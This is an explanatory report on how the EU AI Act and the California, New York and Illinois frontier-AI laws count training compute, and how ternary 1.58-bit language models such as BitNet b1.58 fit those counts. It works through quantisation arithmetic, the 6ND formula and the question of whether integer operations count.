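# FLOP-based compute thresholds and AI models trained or run at 1 to 1.58 bits

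## Compute thresholds, number formats and 1.58-bit models

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, set in law, above which the developer of an AI model takes on extra duties. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The EU's AI Act sets one such threshold at 10^25 operations. In its guidance on the Act, the European Commission tells developers to count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision (the number of bits used to store each number).

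That instruction fits awkwardly with one family of language models, whose weights (the learned numbers that make up most of a model) can only be −1, 0 or +1. When such a model runs, simple additions replace most of its multiplications, so one counted operation can take far less chip work than another. It is an open question whether the count still ranks these models sensibly against conventional ones.

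### Why regulators count training compute

Heim and Koessler (2024) make the fullest case for using training compute as the measure, in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They argue that it tracks capability because of scaling laws, the observed pattern that models trained with more compute make smaller prediction errors, and models with smaller errors tend to do better at practical tasks. Training compute also tracks cost. At the prices they assume, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million and one of 10^25 about $7 million, so a high threshold would not affect small firms. Developers can also calculate the figure before training starts, from the planned architecture and the amount of data, whereas they need a model before they can test its capabilities. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add the practical reason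 that compute combines model size and training set size in a single number.

Everyone in this debate treats training compute as a proxy for danger rather than a measure of it. Compute correlates with prediction error, error with capability, and capability with risk, and Heim and Koessler concede that each of these links is loose. They want thresholds used only as a first filter, followed by closer evaluation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) and *Beyond Training* (2026) reach much the same view, though *Beyond Training* still rates thresholds as a useful pre-screen. The research organisation Epoch AI warns that the proxy may get worse as developers shift compute from initial training to the later training of reasoning, where each operation seems to add more capability.

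Heim and Koessler argue that a developer cannot easily evade a threshold because, for a given architecture and training algorithm, less compute means less capability. Ternary weights change the algorithm, and a developer who uses them can keep the operation count the same while changing the cost of each operation and perhaps how much capability it adds. *Beyond Training* cites four known ways to build a highly capable model below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing components, expanding an existing model, and using more compute when the model is run. It does not include changing the bit width.

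### Operations, rates and a dot product

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as one addition or multiplication of numbers in the computer's format for fractions. FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second. In an example from Heim and Koessler, an Nvidia A100 chip running for a week at its peak 16-bit speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s would execute about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Real training runs fall well short of the peak. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* suggests assuming 30% of the peak for large language models, which would reduce the week's total to about 5.7 × 10^19 FLOP.

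An integer operation is the same kind of arithmetic on whole numbers. Heim and Koessler deliberately write "operations" without specifying the type, because training might one day move away from floating point, but some legislators have been less careful with their wording.

Almost all the work in a language model consists of dot products. A layer takes a list of incoming numbers, the activations, multiplies each by its own weight and adds up the results. With activations 3, 8 and 2 and weights 0.7, −0.6 and 0.2:

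(3 × 0.7) + (8 × −0.6) + (2 × 0.2) = 2.1 − 4.8 + 0.4 = −2.3

Each term takes one multiplication and one addition to a running sum. Engineers call this pair a multiply-accumulate and normally count it as two operations, so this dot product takes three multiply-accumulates, or 6 FLOP. (Adding three numbers takes only two additions, but the convention starts the sum at zero and counts a third.) Epoch AI points out that some profiling software counts the pair as one operation because chips carry it out as a single instruction. A developer who mixes the conventions will therefore be off by a factor of two, regardless of precision. In most layers, each weight is used in one multiply-accumulate per token, the fragment of text a language model handles as a unit. This gives the rule of thumb that running a model takes about two operations per weight per token.

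### What the bits do

A floating-point number works like scientific notation in base two. One bit holds the sign, some bits hold an exponent and the rest hold a fraction:

value = ± 1.fraction × 2^exponent

A format's exponent bits set the range of numbers it can hold, and its fraction bits set how finely it divides that range. For example, 0.7 is 1.4 × 2^−1, so the fraction bits have to record the 0.4. Seven fraction bits give 128 possible values, and the nearest to 0.4 is 51/128, or about 0.398. Three bits give only eight values, and the nearest is 3/8, or 0.375.

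The layouts below follow *Is 4 Bits Enough for EEG Sleep Staging?* (Batizi and Valavi, 2026). The last column shows what 0.7 becomes in each format.

| Format | Sign, exponent and fraction bits | Largest value | 0.7 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1, 8, 23 | about 3.4 × 10^38 | 0.7, to about seven digits |
| BF16 | 1, 8, 7 | about 3.4 × 10^38 | 0.6992 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 1, 4, 3 | 448 | 0.6875 |
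| FP8 (E5M2) | 1, 5, 2 | 57,344 | 0.75 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 1, 2, 1 | 6 | 0.5 |
| INT8 | none; whole numbers | 127 | 1 |

As *Golden Ruler* (Vasilev, 2026) notes, BF16, the usual format for training large models, is the upper half of an FP32 number, with the same range but a much coarser fraction. FP8 has two variants because designers can use the eight bits for more range or finer precision. FP4 has so few bits that it can represent only 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6. INT8 values are evenly spaced, one apart, so on its own the format is useless for weights that mostly lie between −1 and 1.

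A shared scaling factor solves that problem. The software picks one ordinary number for a whole group of values, divides them all by it, and stores the rounded results next to the factor. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *INT v.s. FP*, describe the common choice, which is to map the largest value in the group to the largest value of the format. For the three weights above the factor is 0.7/127, and the stored integers are 127, −109 and 36. The dot product then runs entirely on whole numbers:

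(3 × 127) + (8 × −109) + (2 × 36) = −419

Multiplying −419 by 0.7/127 gives −2.309; the true value is −2.3. The factor is applied only once, after the sum. *Cruella* (2026) describes a chip design for 4-bit models that relies on the same property. Because the numbers in a group share a scale, the hardware can multiply the small numbers first and apply the scale at the end.

A group can be an entire matrix, one channel of it, or a short block. Shorter blocks usually give better accuracy but need more factors. The factors also take up space, so a format uses slightly more bits per value than its name indicates. In MXFP4, an industry standard, 32 four-bit values share one 8-bit factor, for a total of 4.25 bits per value. Nvidia's NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 and comes to 4.5 bits.

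### Weights of −1, 0 and +1

The best-known ternary design is BitNet b1.58, which Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Era of 1-bit LLMs*, introduced at Microsoft Research. Their rounding rule divides each weight by the average size of all the weights in the matrix, rounds to the nearest whole number, and cuts off anything beyond −1 or +1. Applied to the same three weights, whose average size is 0.5, the division gives 1.4, −1.2 and 0.4, and the rounding gives +1, −1 and 0. The dot product becomes:

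3 − 8 = −5, and −5 × 0.5 = −2.5

This calculation has no multiplication by a weight. A weight of +1 means "add this activation", −1 means "subtract it" and 0 means "skip it". The one remaining multiplication applies the scale, once per sum rather than once per weight. In a layer with 4,096 inputs, each output therefore needs one or two multiplications instead of 4,096. A second may be needed because BitNet also scales its activations, with one factor per token. The result is less accurate, at −2.5 compared with −2.3 in full precision.

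By the usual convention, this is still a dot product of three terms, which counts as 6 FLOP. The arithmetic itself consists of one addition, one subtraction and a scaling step, and if the activations are integers, the addition and subtraction may not count as floating-point operations at all.

The figure of 1.58 bits comes from the number of values a ternary weight can take, which is three. Since *b* bits can distinguish 2^*b* possibilities and *n* ternary weights have 3^*n* possible combinations, storing them requires 2^*b* ≥ 3^*n*, or at least log2(3) ≈ 1.585 bits per weight. Computers can get close to this minimum by packing five ternary weights into an 8-bit byte, which has room for their 3^5 = 243 combinations among its 256 values and so uses 1.6 bits per weight. Scaling factors add a little more. PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026) gives 1.71 effective bits per weight for the company's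 ternary model and 1.125 for a binary version whose weights are only −1 or +1. Both figures are 0.125 bits above the theoretical minimum, which is the space taken by a 16-bit scaling factor when 128 weights share it.

"1.58-bit" describes only the weights. In BitNet b1.58 the activations have 8 bits, as is usual. Activations are harder to reduce to so few bits because, unlike trained weights, they change with every input. Chen and colleagues also stress that the activations of language models contain outliers, rare values far larger than the rest. One outlier in a group increases the scaling factor so much that the ordinary values all round to nearly the same number. Ma and colleagues also leave the embedding, the table that turns tokens into numbers, at full precision. The typical operation in a ternary layer is therefore the addition of an 8-bit integer. Treating it as the addition of two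 1.58-bit numbers would misjudge both the resources it needs and how much it should count in a total of operations.

### Trained at low precision, or only run at it

Developers can make a low-bit model in two ways. The first is post-training quantisation, in which they train a model as usual, typically in BF16, and then round the weights. This takes little compute and tends to do little harm to performance down to 8 bits, but the loss becomes noticeable below that. Batizi and Valavi tested small networks that classify sleep stages from brain signals. Every 8- and 16-bit format stayed within 0.45 percentage points of the FP32 score, while 4-bit weights and activations lowered one network's score by between 2 and 3 points. Those networks have at most a few hundred thousand weights, so the figures do not apply to language models, but the same pattern is familiar there.

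In quantisation-aware training, the model computes with rounded weights so that it can learn to compensate for the rounding. Training also needs a higher-precision copy of the weights, called the latent weights, because a single update is usually far too small to move a weight from 0 to +1. Updates accumulate in the latent weights, which the software rounds to ternary values at each step. Rounding also has no useful slope for the learning algorithm to follow, so the standard trick, according to Batizi and Valavi, is to treat its derivative as one.

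A model described as "quantisation-aware" was not necessarily trained at low precision throughout. A developer can take a finished 16-bit model and add a brief period of quantisation-aware training, so that nearly all of the training compute was conventional. Ma and colleagues trained BitNet b1.58 from scratch with ternary weights, whereas PrismML based its ternary Bonsai 27B on Qwen3.6 27B, an existing model that takes up about 54 GB at 16 bits and 5.9 GB in the ternary version. The BitNet and Bonsai designs do the same kind of arithmetic on a user's laptop, but they were trained very differently, and a training-compute threshold applies only to training.

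Rounding the weights also doesn't guarantee that the arithmetic during training is less computationally demanding. Quantisation-aware training often only simulates the low-bit format, so the values are ternary but the chip still multiplies them as 16-bit numbers. Running the training arithmetic itself in few bits is a separate achievement. *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* (Hu, Luschi and Balanca, 2026) describes FP8 training as well established and FP4 as the harder target, and its FP4 experiments on a model with 8 billion parameters partly relied on software emulation.

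### Two ways to get the order wrong

A threshold sorts models by operation count, so the natural test is whether it sorts them correctly. It misranks two models when model A has the higher count but model B is ahead. "Ahead" can mean two things, and each needs a separate test.

Operation counts misrank two models against capability when the model with the lower count does better on the same benchmarks. Suppose a ternary model took 2 × 10^25 operations to train and a BF16 model took 0.9 × 10^25. The EU's threshold falls between them, and the 30% error that the Commission allows in developers' estimates would not reverse their order, as a fair test should require. If the BF16 model is more capable, the extra duties fall on the wrong model. A single pair like this proves little, however, because operation counts also misrank models of ordinary precision. The Commission's worked examples include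 a language model with 600 million parameters and a count of 1.3 × 10^23, and another with 3.8 billion parameters and a count of 7.5 × 10^22. The smaller model has the higher count because its developer trained it on eleven times as much text, but it would not be very surprising if the larger one were more capable. The useful test is whether such errors are more common when models of different bit widths are compared than among 16-bit models alone.

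Misranking against resources means that B, again with the lower count, used more energy, chip time or money. The tester has to say which resource they mean, since a run can use little electricity and still occupy expensive chips for months.

The two tests can give opposite results for the same pair of models. Ma and colleagues report that, from 3 billion parameters upwards, their ternary models match 16-bit models of the same size trained on the same number of tokens, which have roughly the same operation count. If this holds for much larger models, equal counting ranks ternary models correctly by capability but overstates the resources they would need on suitable hardware. If larger ternary models fall behind, equal counting overstates their capability as well. Regulators should worry most about a ternary model that is more capable than its count suggests, but that would require a low-precision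 operation to add more capability than a 16-bit one.

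## Which operations each rule counts

The AI Act sets its compute threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations. Laws in three American states set theirs at 10^26 and count integer operations as well as floating-point ones. This difference hardly matters for a model trained in BF16, but it could matter for a ternary model, because most of its forward pass (the calculation that takes an input through the layers to an output) consists of integer additions.

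| Rule | Threshold | Main duties above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51(2) | More than 10^25 "floating point operations" | Model evaluations, incident reports, cybersecurity | In force; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| European Commission guidelines, paragraph 17 | More than 10^23 FLOP, for models that generate language, or images or video from text | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | Not binding; version of July 2025 |
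| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" | Transparency and incident reports; published safety framework for large developers | Enacted 29 September 2025; implementation under way |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | Similar to California | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Same as California | Similar to California, plus yearly independent audits for large developers | Most provisions from 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
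| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations"; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |

### The two European lines

Under Article 51(2), a general-purpose model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The developer can contest the classification, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. So if equal counting puts a ternary model on the wrong side of the threshold, officials can correct the error case by case.

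The Commission must also amend the threshold when technology makes that necessary. Article 51(3) gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples, and ternary training might qualify as both. The threshold was still 10^25 in the consolidated text dated 27 July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. That text includes the changes made by the Digital Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended much of the Act that month. The page marks amended passages, and Article 51 has none.

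The lower threshold, 10^23 operations, comes from the European Commission's guidelines, not the Act. The Commission introduced it as an indicative test of whether a model is general-purpose, reasoning that 10^23 is typical for a model with a billion parameters and a large training set. A model trained with 10^24 operations is still not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, while a model below the threshold can be if it competently performs a wide range of tasks.

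The two thresholds also count different compute. For the 10^23 threshold, a developer counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, the developer counts all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including compute used to generate synthetic training data, unless that data is publicly accessible. If the developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, all 100 count. The Commission excludes evaluations, failed experiments, training a larger model that the developer distils into a smaller one, and recomputing activations to save memory.

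The guidelines show how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, but they are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and models on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has promised to review the guidelines when experience or technology requires it. As of May 2026, the publication page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), listed only the original version of 18 July 2025.

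### Three states and one definition

California law defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". According to AGORA's unofficial copy of the statute, *California SB 53* (2025), the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The statute does not mention synthetic data, which the European Commission covers at length, so the same model could have a higher count under EU rules than under California's.

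New York's *Section 1420* (New York State Senate, 2026) and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly) use the same definition almost word for word. In all three states, the heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates have annual revenue above $500 million. Illinois was the third state to pass such a law, on 6 July 2026, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies the yearly independent audit as the main way it goes further than the other two. The law firm Wilson Sonsini lists the two dates on which the Illinois law's provisions take effect.

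These definitions set more rigid thresholds than the European one. They contain no rebuttable presumption and no official power to designate a model below 10^26. They also give no counting method, error margin or rule on precision. A developer has to infer that integer and floating-point operations go into one total, and that an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one. Both inferences seem natural, since the text doesn't mention weighting operations or counting them separately.

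By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state's legal definition of a frontier model. The department has to consider how easily a developer can tell in advance whether the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Those criteria favour counting operations equally at every precision, because an outsider who knows a model's size and training data can estimate its operations without knowing which parts of the training ran at which precision. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, still lists the choice of which companies to cover among the design decisions California has to make.

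The wording comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order set 10^26 as a provisional figure until officials defined better technical conditions, but they never replaced it. Forum user academia_hack quoted the clause in *What's with floating point operations and AI regulations?* and asked what it meant.

Two earlier state bills set a minimum training cost as well as an operation count. Under the California State Assembly's *SB 1047*, the 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, a model had to exceed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train at average cloud prices to be covered. New York's first version of the RAISE Act had a similar test. New York's governor signed that version in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York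 Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) then replaced the whole article and dropped the cost test.

A limit on training cost, unlike a limit on operations, would have let developers perform more operations if low-precision hardware made each one cheaper. At the prices Heim and Koessler assume, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. If ternary hardware halved the cost of each operation, a developer could perform 2.9 × 10^26 before reaching that limit. Current laws instead use the developer's revenue, which doesn't depend on how the developer trained the model.

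### Equal counting and the 30% margin

In paragraph 125 of the guidelines the Commission states that "all operations should be counted equally, independently of floating-point precision". This applies to both of the methods it suggests. In the first, the developer multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and their utilisation (the share of the peak they achieved). In the second, the developer works from the model's architecture, and for many large language models the formula is:

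training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The second formula has no term for precision, so it counts operations at every precision equally. The chip-based method uses the chip's peak speed, which depends on precision. One of the Commission's examples is a language model that took 370,000 hours of chip time on Nvidia H100s. At a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s and 50% utilisation, that is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The H100's peak is roughly twice as high in FP8. If the developer had used FP8 at the same utilisation, the same chip time would have counted as 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the developer could have processed twice as many tokens. Counting all operations equally therefore measures the amount of training, regardless of how much chip time it takes.

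Bit-weighted counting counts operations in proportion to their bit widths. Under this rule, a developer could switch a training run from 16-bit precision to FP8 and perform twice as many operations without increasing the model's official compute.

The case for equal counting comes mainly from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers. Its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute recommends counting every numerical operation the same, whether integer or floating-point, because the total number of operations is "the primary driver of capabilities". The Forum acknowledges that the computational workload may differ with precision, but treats this difference as irrelevant because the purpose of a threshold is to identify capable models.

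This principle is reasonable, and it isn't obviously self-serving, because bit-weighted counting would give the Forum's members lower official totals as they move from 16 bits to 8. But the Forum appeals to expert consensus and presents no measurements. Its examples are FP16 and FP8, where it is fairly safe to assume that each operation adds the same capability. Applying the principle to ternary weights requires evidence about how much capability each operation adds.

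Paragraph 123 lets developers choose any method that is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. The Commission allows for the difficulty of estimating compute before training is finished, and it expects developers to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties. The Forum is stricter about approximations and would accept them only if together they change the total by less than 5%.

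The margin describes how far an honest estimate may be from the truth, and does not raise the threshold to 1.3 × 10^25. If a developer reports 0.8 × 10^25, the true figure can be anywhere from 0.56 × 10^25 to 1.04 × 10^25, so it may exceed the threshold. For any report between about 0.77 × 10^25 and 1.43 × 10^25, the true figure could be on either side of the threshold. The margin also does not cover the factor-of-two error from counting each multiply-accumulate as one operation.

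### Is an integer addition a floating-point operation?

American law counts both integer and floating-point operations. In the EU, it is unclear whether integer operations count, because the threshold is set in floating-point operations. Point 67 on the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". It describes these numbers as a subset of the real numbers, typically stored on computers as an integer of fixed precision scaled by a power of a fixed base. The Digital Omnibus changed other parts of Article 3, but the extract in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* shows no change to point 67.

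For a ternary layer with 4,096 inputs, the usual convention gives 8,192 FLOP per output, although nearly all of the operations actually performed are integer additions and subtractions. If Article 3(67) is read narrowly, only the one or two multiplications that apply the scale are counted, so the layer's forward pass adds almost nothing to the total.

Several things support the narrow reading. Engineers normally distinguish integer from floating-point arithmetic, and chip makers quote separate speeds for them. The American order had already used the phrase "integer or floating-point operations" when the EU adopted its Act in 2024, so European legislators could have used the broader wording but did not. Paragraph 125's rule that operations count equally "independently of floating-point precision" may mean only that FP32, BF16 and FP8 operations count the same, with integers outside its scope.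 Even if the Commission did mean to include integers, its guidelines are non-binding and cannot widen a definition in the Act.

The broad reading starts from the words "all operations" in the rule in paragraph 125. The definition also gives it some support, because it first describes a set of numbers and then how computers typically store them. The number 3 belongs to that set, as 3 × 2^0, even when a chip stores it as an integer. The word "involving" is loose enough that one could fairly say a ternary layer's whole calculation involves floating-point numbers, since its integers are rounded and rescaled floating-point activations and the layer converts its result back to floating point at the end.

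Neither side can rely on the literal text alone, because it would include every assignment, meaning every time a program copies a floating-point number from one place to another. No one counts those, and the Commission's own formula leaves them out. The drafters evidently did not write the definition as instructions for counting.

The practical effects favour the broad reading. Suppose a developer trains a ternary model whose total is 1.2 × 10^25 operations by the usual formula. The forward pass makes up about a third of that, since it accounts for two of the six operations per parameter and token. If the developer only simulates ternary weights and the chips multiply them as 16-bit numbers, every operation is floating-point on any reading and the model exceeds the threshold. If a second developer runs the same forward pass in integer arithmetic, the narrow reading reduces the total to about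 0.8 × 10^25. Two identical models would then fall on opposite sides of the threshold because of the software used to train them. The gap is 50% of the lower figure, so the 30% margin would not cover it.

Synthetic data makes the gap larger. Generating text takes only forward passes, so if a ternary model generates the training data, the narrow reading excludes nearly all of that computation from the count.

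A developer close to the threshold should therefore count integer operations and keep the narrow reading as an argument to make in court. The Commission could clarify its position by adding the word "integer" to paragraph 125 in its next revision. Changing the definition itself would probably require legislation, because it is in point 67 of Article 3, and the Commission's power to amend covers the thresholds in Article 51.

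Heim and Koessler's 2024 advice to write simply "operations" would have prevented the problem. It would also cover models with one-bit weights and activations, which the American wording may miss. A chip running such a model can replace much of the arithmetic with logical comparisons of bits, and it is debatable whether those are integer operations. The first version of New York's RAISE Act came close to this advice by referring to "computational operations" and giving integer and floating-point ones only as examples, but the 2026 amendment replaced this with California's phrase. Secondary accounts often leave out integer operations altogether. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes all three state thresholds as 10^26 "floating-point operations", so a developer who relied on the summary would face the European question again.

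### The proposal for an American line at 10^25

The United States has had no federal compute threshold since the executive order was revoked. In October 2026 a draft bill written by the AI developer Anthropic began to circulate in Congress, with a threshold of 10^25, a tenth of the figure in the three states. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that Politico obtained the confidential draft and that a company spokesperson called its contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on".

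David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objected within days. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces his post of 17 October, in which he asked whether 10^25 was still the frontier. He wrote that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill as drafted would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He is also sceptical of the wider case for regulation, and suggested in an interview reported in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) that fears of AI harming people had become a panic.

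Sacks returned to the threshold on 30 November. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts leading models at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Sacks argued that large laboratories could absorb the costs of the rules more easily than smaller firms and independent developers. On that view, a safety law written by a leading laboratory would also protect it from competitors.

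Anthropic publicly argues for federal legislation in general. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, cites the risks of biological attacks, widespread job losses and loss of human control. Those are reasons to regulate powerful models, but they don't explain why the threshold should be 10^25 rather than 10^26. One possible reason is in the findings of California's statute, which include a warning that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future. A low threshold also makes sense if it is only a first filter, as Heim and Koessler recommend, and the duties immediately above it are light, but much less sense if every model above it faces the full set of rules.

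Sacks's comparison with the frontier also applies to the EU. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP matches the most advanced models, but a model trained with a hundredth of their compute is unlikely to match them. His point about cost depends more on how legislators design the rest of the law. A revenue test like the one in the three states would exempt most small firms from the heaviest duties wherever Congress set the compute threshold.

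Low-precision training would strengthen the cost objection, because a firm with cheaper operations could reach the threshold on a smaller budget. Press reports give the unit of the proposed threshold as FLOPs, but this is weak evidence of which operations the draft would count, because summaries of the state laws often omit the word "integer".

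## Counting the operations in a ternary training run

Only some of the arithmetic in training uses ternary weights, so a developer counting the operations in a ternary run has to know what happens in each step. In a step, the model processes a batch of text, and the software measures how wrong its predictions were (the loss), calculates how each weight contributed to the loss, and adjusts the weights slightly. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) published the training code for BitNet b1.58 along with their results in *BitNet*, so readers can follow a small layer through one step.

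### One training step

The step begins with the latent weights. For the three weights used earlier, 0.7, −0.6 and 0.2, the average size is 0.5, and rounding gives +1, −1 and 0. The layer then normalises its incoming activations and rounds them to 8 bits, with one scale per token. Leaving out the normalisation, activations of 3, 8 and 2 become 48, 127 and 32, with a scale of 8/127. The forward product is:

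48 − 127 = −79, and −79 × 8/127 × 0.5 ≈ −2.49

With unrounded activations the answer was −2.5, so the 8-bit rounding costs very little here.

The training code gets the same answer by multiplying the scales back in before the matrix multiplication, which turns the ternary weights into the ordinary floating-point numbers 0.5, −0.5 and 0. It then calls the standard matrix-multiplication routine, so the chip performs all three multiplications. Wang and colleagues say this code is suitable only for training and needs further work to be efficient. Only their separate code for running a finished model replaces multiplications with additions. Krause, Wang and Winterhalder (2026), in *BitHEP*, trained BitNet versions of particle-physics models in the same way, multiplying in 32 or 64 bits because current graphics processors (GPUs) cannot calculate efficiently with ternary weights.

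Next comes the backward pass, which works out gradients. A gradient is the amount by which the loss would change if a particular number rose slightly. Suppose the loss would rise by 0.2 for each unit added to this layer's output. The layer then needs two sets of gradients. The gradients for its inputs, which it hands back to the layer before, use the ternary weights:

0.2 × (0.5, −0.5, 0) = (0.1, −0.1, 0)

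The gradients for its weights use the rounded activations instead:

0.2 × (3.02, 8, 2.02) ≈ (0.60, 1.60, 0.40)

These gradients are for the ternary weights, but the software has to update the latent ones. Rounding has no useful slope, so the code applies the gradients directly to the latent weights, a trick called the straight-through estimator.

Finally, the optimiser updates the latent weights. The simplest method multiplies each gradient by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the corresponding weight. With a learning rate of 0.01, the latent weights become 0.694, −0.616 and 0.196. They still round to +1, −1 and 0, and only the scale changes, from 0.5 to 0.502. BitNet uses an optimiser called Adam, which also keeps running averages of each gradient and of its square.

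Wang and colleagues found that raising the learning rate worked best when updates were too small to change the ternary weights. Their 3-billion-parameter BitNet had a starting rate of 0.0012, six times that of the 16-bit model they compared it with. The learning rate does not affect the number of operations per token.

| Part of the step | What it combines | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Latent weights | The stored copy that training updates | High, typically BF16 |
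| Weight rounding | Latent weights and their average size | Result has 1.58 bits |
| Activation rounding | Activations and the largest one for each token | Result has 8 bits |
| Forward product | Ternary weights and 8-bit activations | Low-bit values, but the published code multiplies them in floating point |
| Gradients for inputs | Output gradients and ternary weights | High × 1.58 bits |
| Gradients for weights | Output gradients and 8-bit activations | High × 8 bits |
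| Optimiser update | Weight gradients, running averages and latent weights | High |

### Where the six in 6ND comes from

Almost all the work is in three matrix products: the forward product and the two sets of gradients. Take a layer with *n* inputs and *m* outputs that processes *T* tokens. If *X* holds the activations, *W* the weights, *Y* the outputs and *G* the gradients, the products are:

forward: *Y* = *X* *W*

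gradients for inputs: *G*_X = *G*_Y *W*ᵀ

gradients for weights: *G*_W = *X*ᵀ *G*_Y

Each product takes *T* × *n* × *m* multiply-accumulates, or 2*Tnm* operations. Since *n* × *m* is the number of weights in the layer, that is two operations per weight per token. For a model with *N* parameters trained on *D* tokens, the total is:

*C* = 2*ND* + 2*ND* + 2*ND* = 6*ND*

*W* does not appear in the product for the weight gradients, so that third of the training compute consists of ordinary multiplications and additions of gradients and activations, even if every weight is ternary. A chip designed for ternary weights could therefore avoid multiplications in at most two thirds of the training compute.

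Fine-tuning with some weights frozen (held fixed) confirms the division. A developer who never updates a weight doesn't need its gradient, so Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025) count four operations per token for a frozen weight and six for any other in *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service.

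The formula leaves out the operations for Adam and for rounding. With a batch of a million tokens, the size Wang and colleagues used, the three products take six million operations per weight. Adam adds about fifteen and rounding a few more, so both are negligible.

Attention, the part of a language model that relates tokens to each other, is a larger omission. It multiplies activations by other activations, so these multiplications involve no weights. For a sequence of *n* tokens and a model of width *d* (the number of activations per token), attention increases the total by a fraction of about *n*/(12*d*). Wang and colleagues trained their 3-billion-parameter BitNet, which has a width of 3,200, on sequences of 2,048 tokens, so attention added about 5%. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare 3.8 × 10^25 operations by the simple formula with 4.06 × 10^25 by a detailed count, a difference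 of about 6%.

The European Commission (2025) limits the formula to models whose parameter count is much larger than a twelfth of the number of tokens in their context. Every language model meets this condition. The expression *n*/12*d* suggests that the condition should use the model's width instead of its parameter count, which would exclude some models trained on very long texts.

*D* includes repeated text. In one of the Commission's examples, a model makes 164 passes over the same 61 billion tokens, which the Commission counts as about 10 trillion tokens. *N* includes only the parameters that are active for each token, so it is smaller than the total parameter count in mixture-of-experts models, where each token passes through only part of the network.

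### Zero weights

Krause and colleagues count the forward pass of a ternary layer differently, by separating three kinds of operation. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, their formulas give the following totals per token:

| Kind of operation | Ordinary layer | Ternary layer |
|---|---|---|
| Floating-point operations, including scaling | 33.55 million | 0.02 million |
| Integer additions | none | up to 16.77 million |
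| Sign operations (keep, flip or skip an activation) | none | 16.78 million |
| All operations | 33.55 million | up to 33.57 million |

If a sign operation counts as the multiplication it replaces, the usual estimate of two operations per weight remains almost exactly right. If sign operations don't count, the forward-pass total halves. If only floating-point operations count, the total falls by a factor of about 2,000.

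The ternary totals are upper limits because a weight of zero adds nothing to the sum. Whether to count zero weights is a separate question from how to treat integers, and there is some support for leaving the zeros out. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the non-zero parameters of sparse models, such as those that follow Nvidia's 2:4 pattern, in which two of every four weights are zero. The pattern is regular, so the chip can skip the zeros and save time.

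The zeros in a ternary model, by contrast, can be anywhere in the matrix, and they move as training proceeds. The published BitNet code multiplies by them as it would by any other number. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue that developers should count the compute they actually use, specifically including multiplications by zero that the hardware performs but doesn't strictly need to. They want to leave developers as little room as possible to lower their official totals by redefining what counts.

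Training also continues to update weights whose ternary value is zero. In the example above, the third ternary weight was 0, but its latent copy moved from 0.2 to 0.196. Without a gradient, a weight that reached zero would stay there. So even a chip that skipped zeros in the other two products would have to calculate the weight gradients in full.

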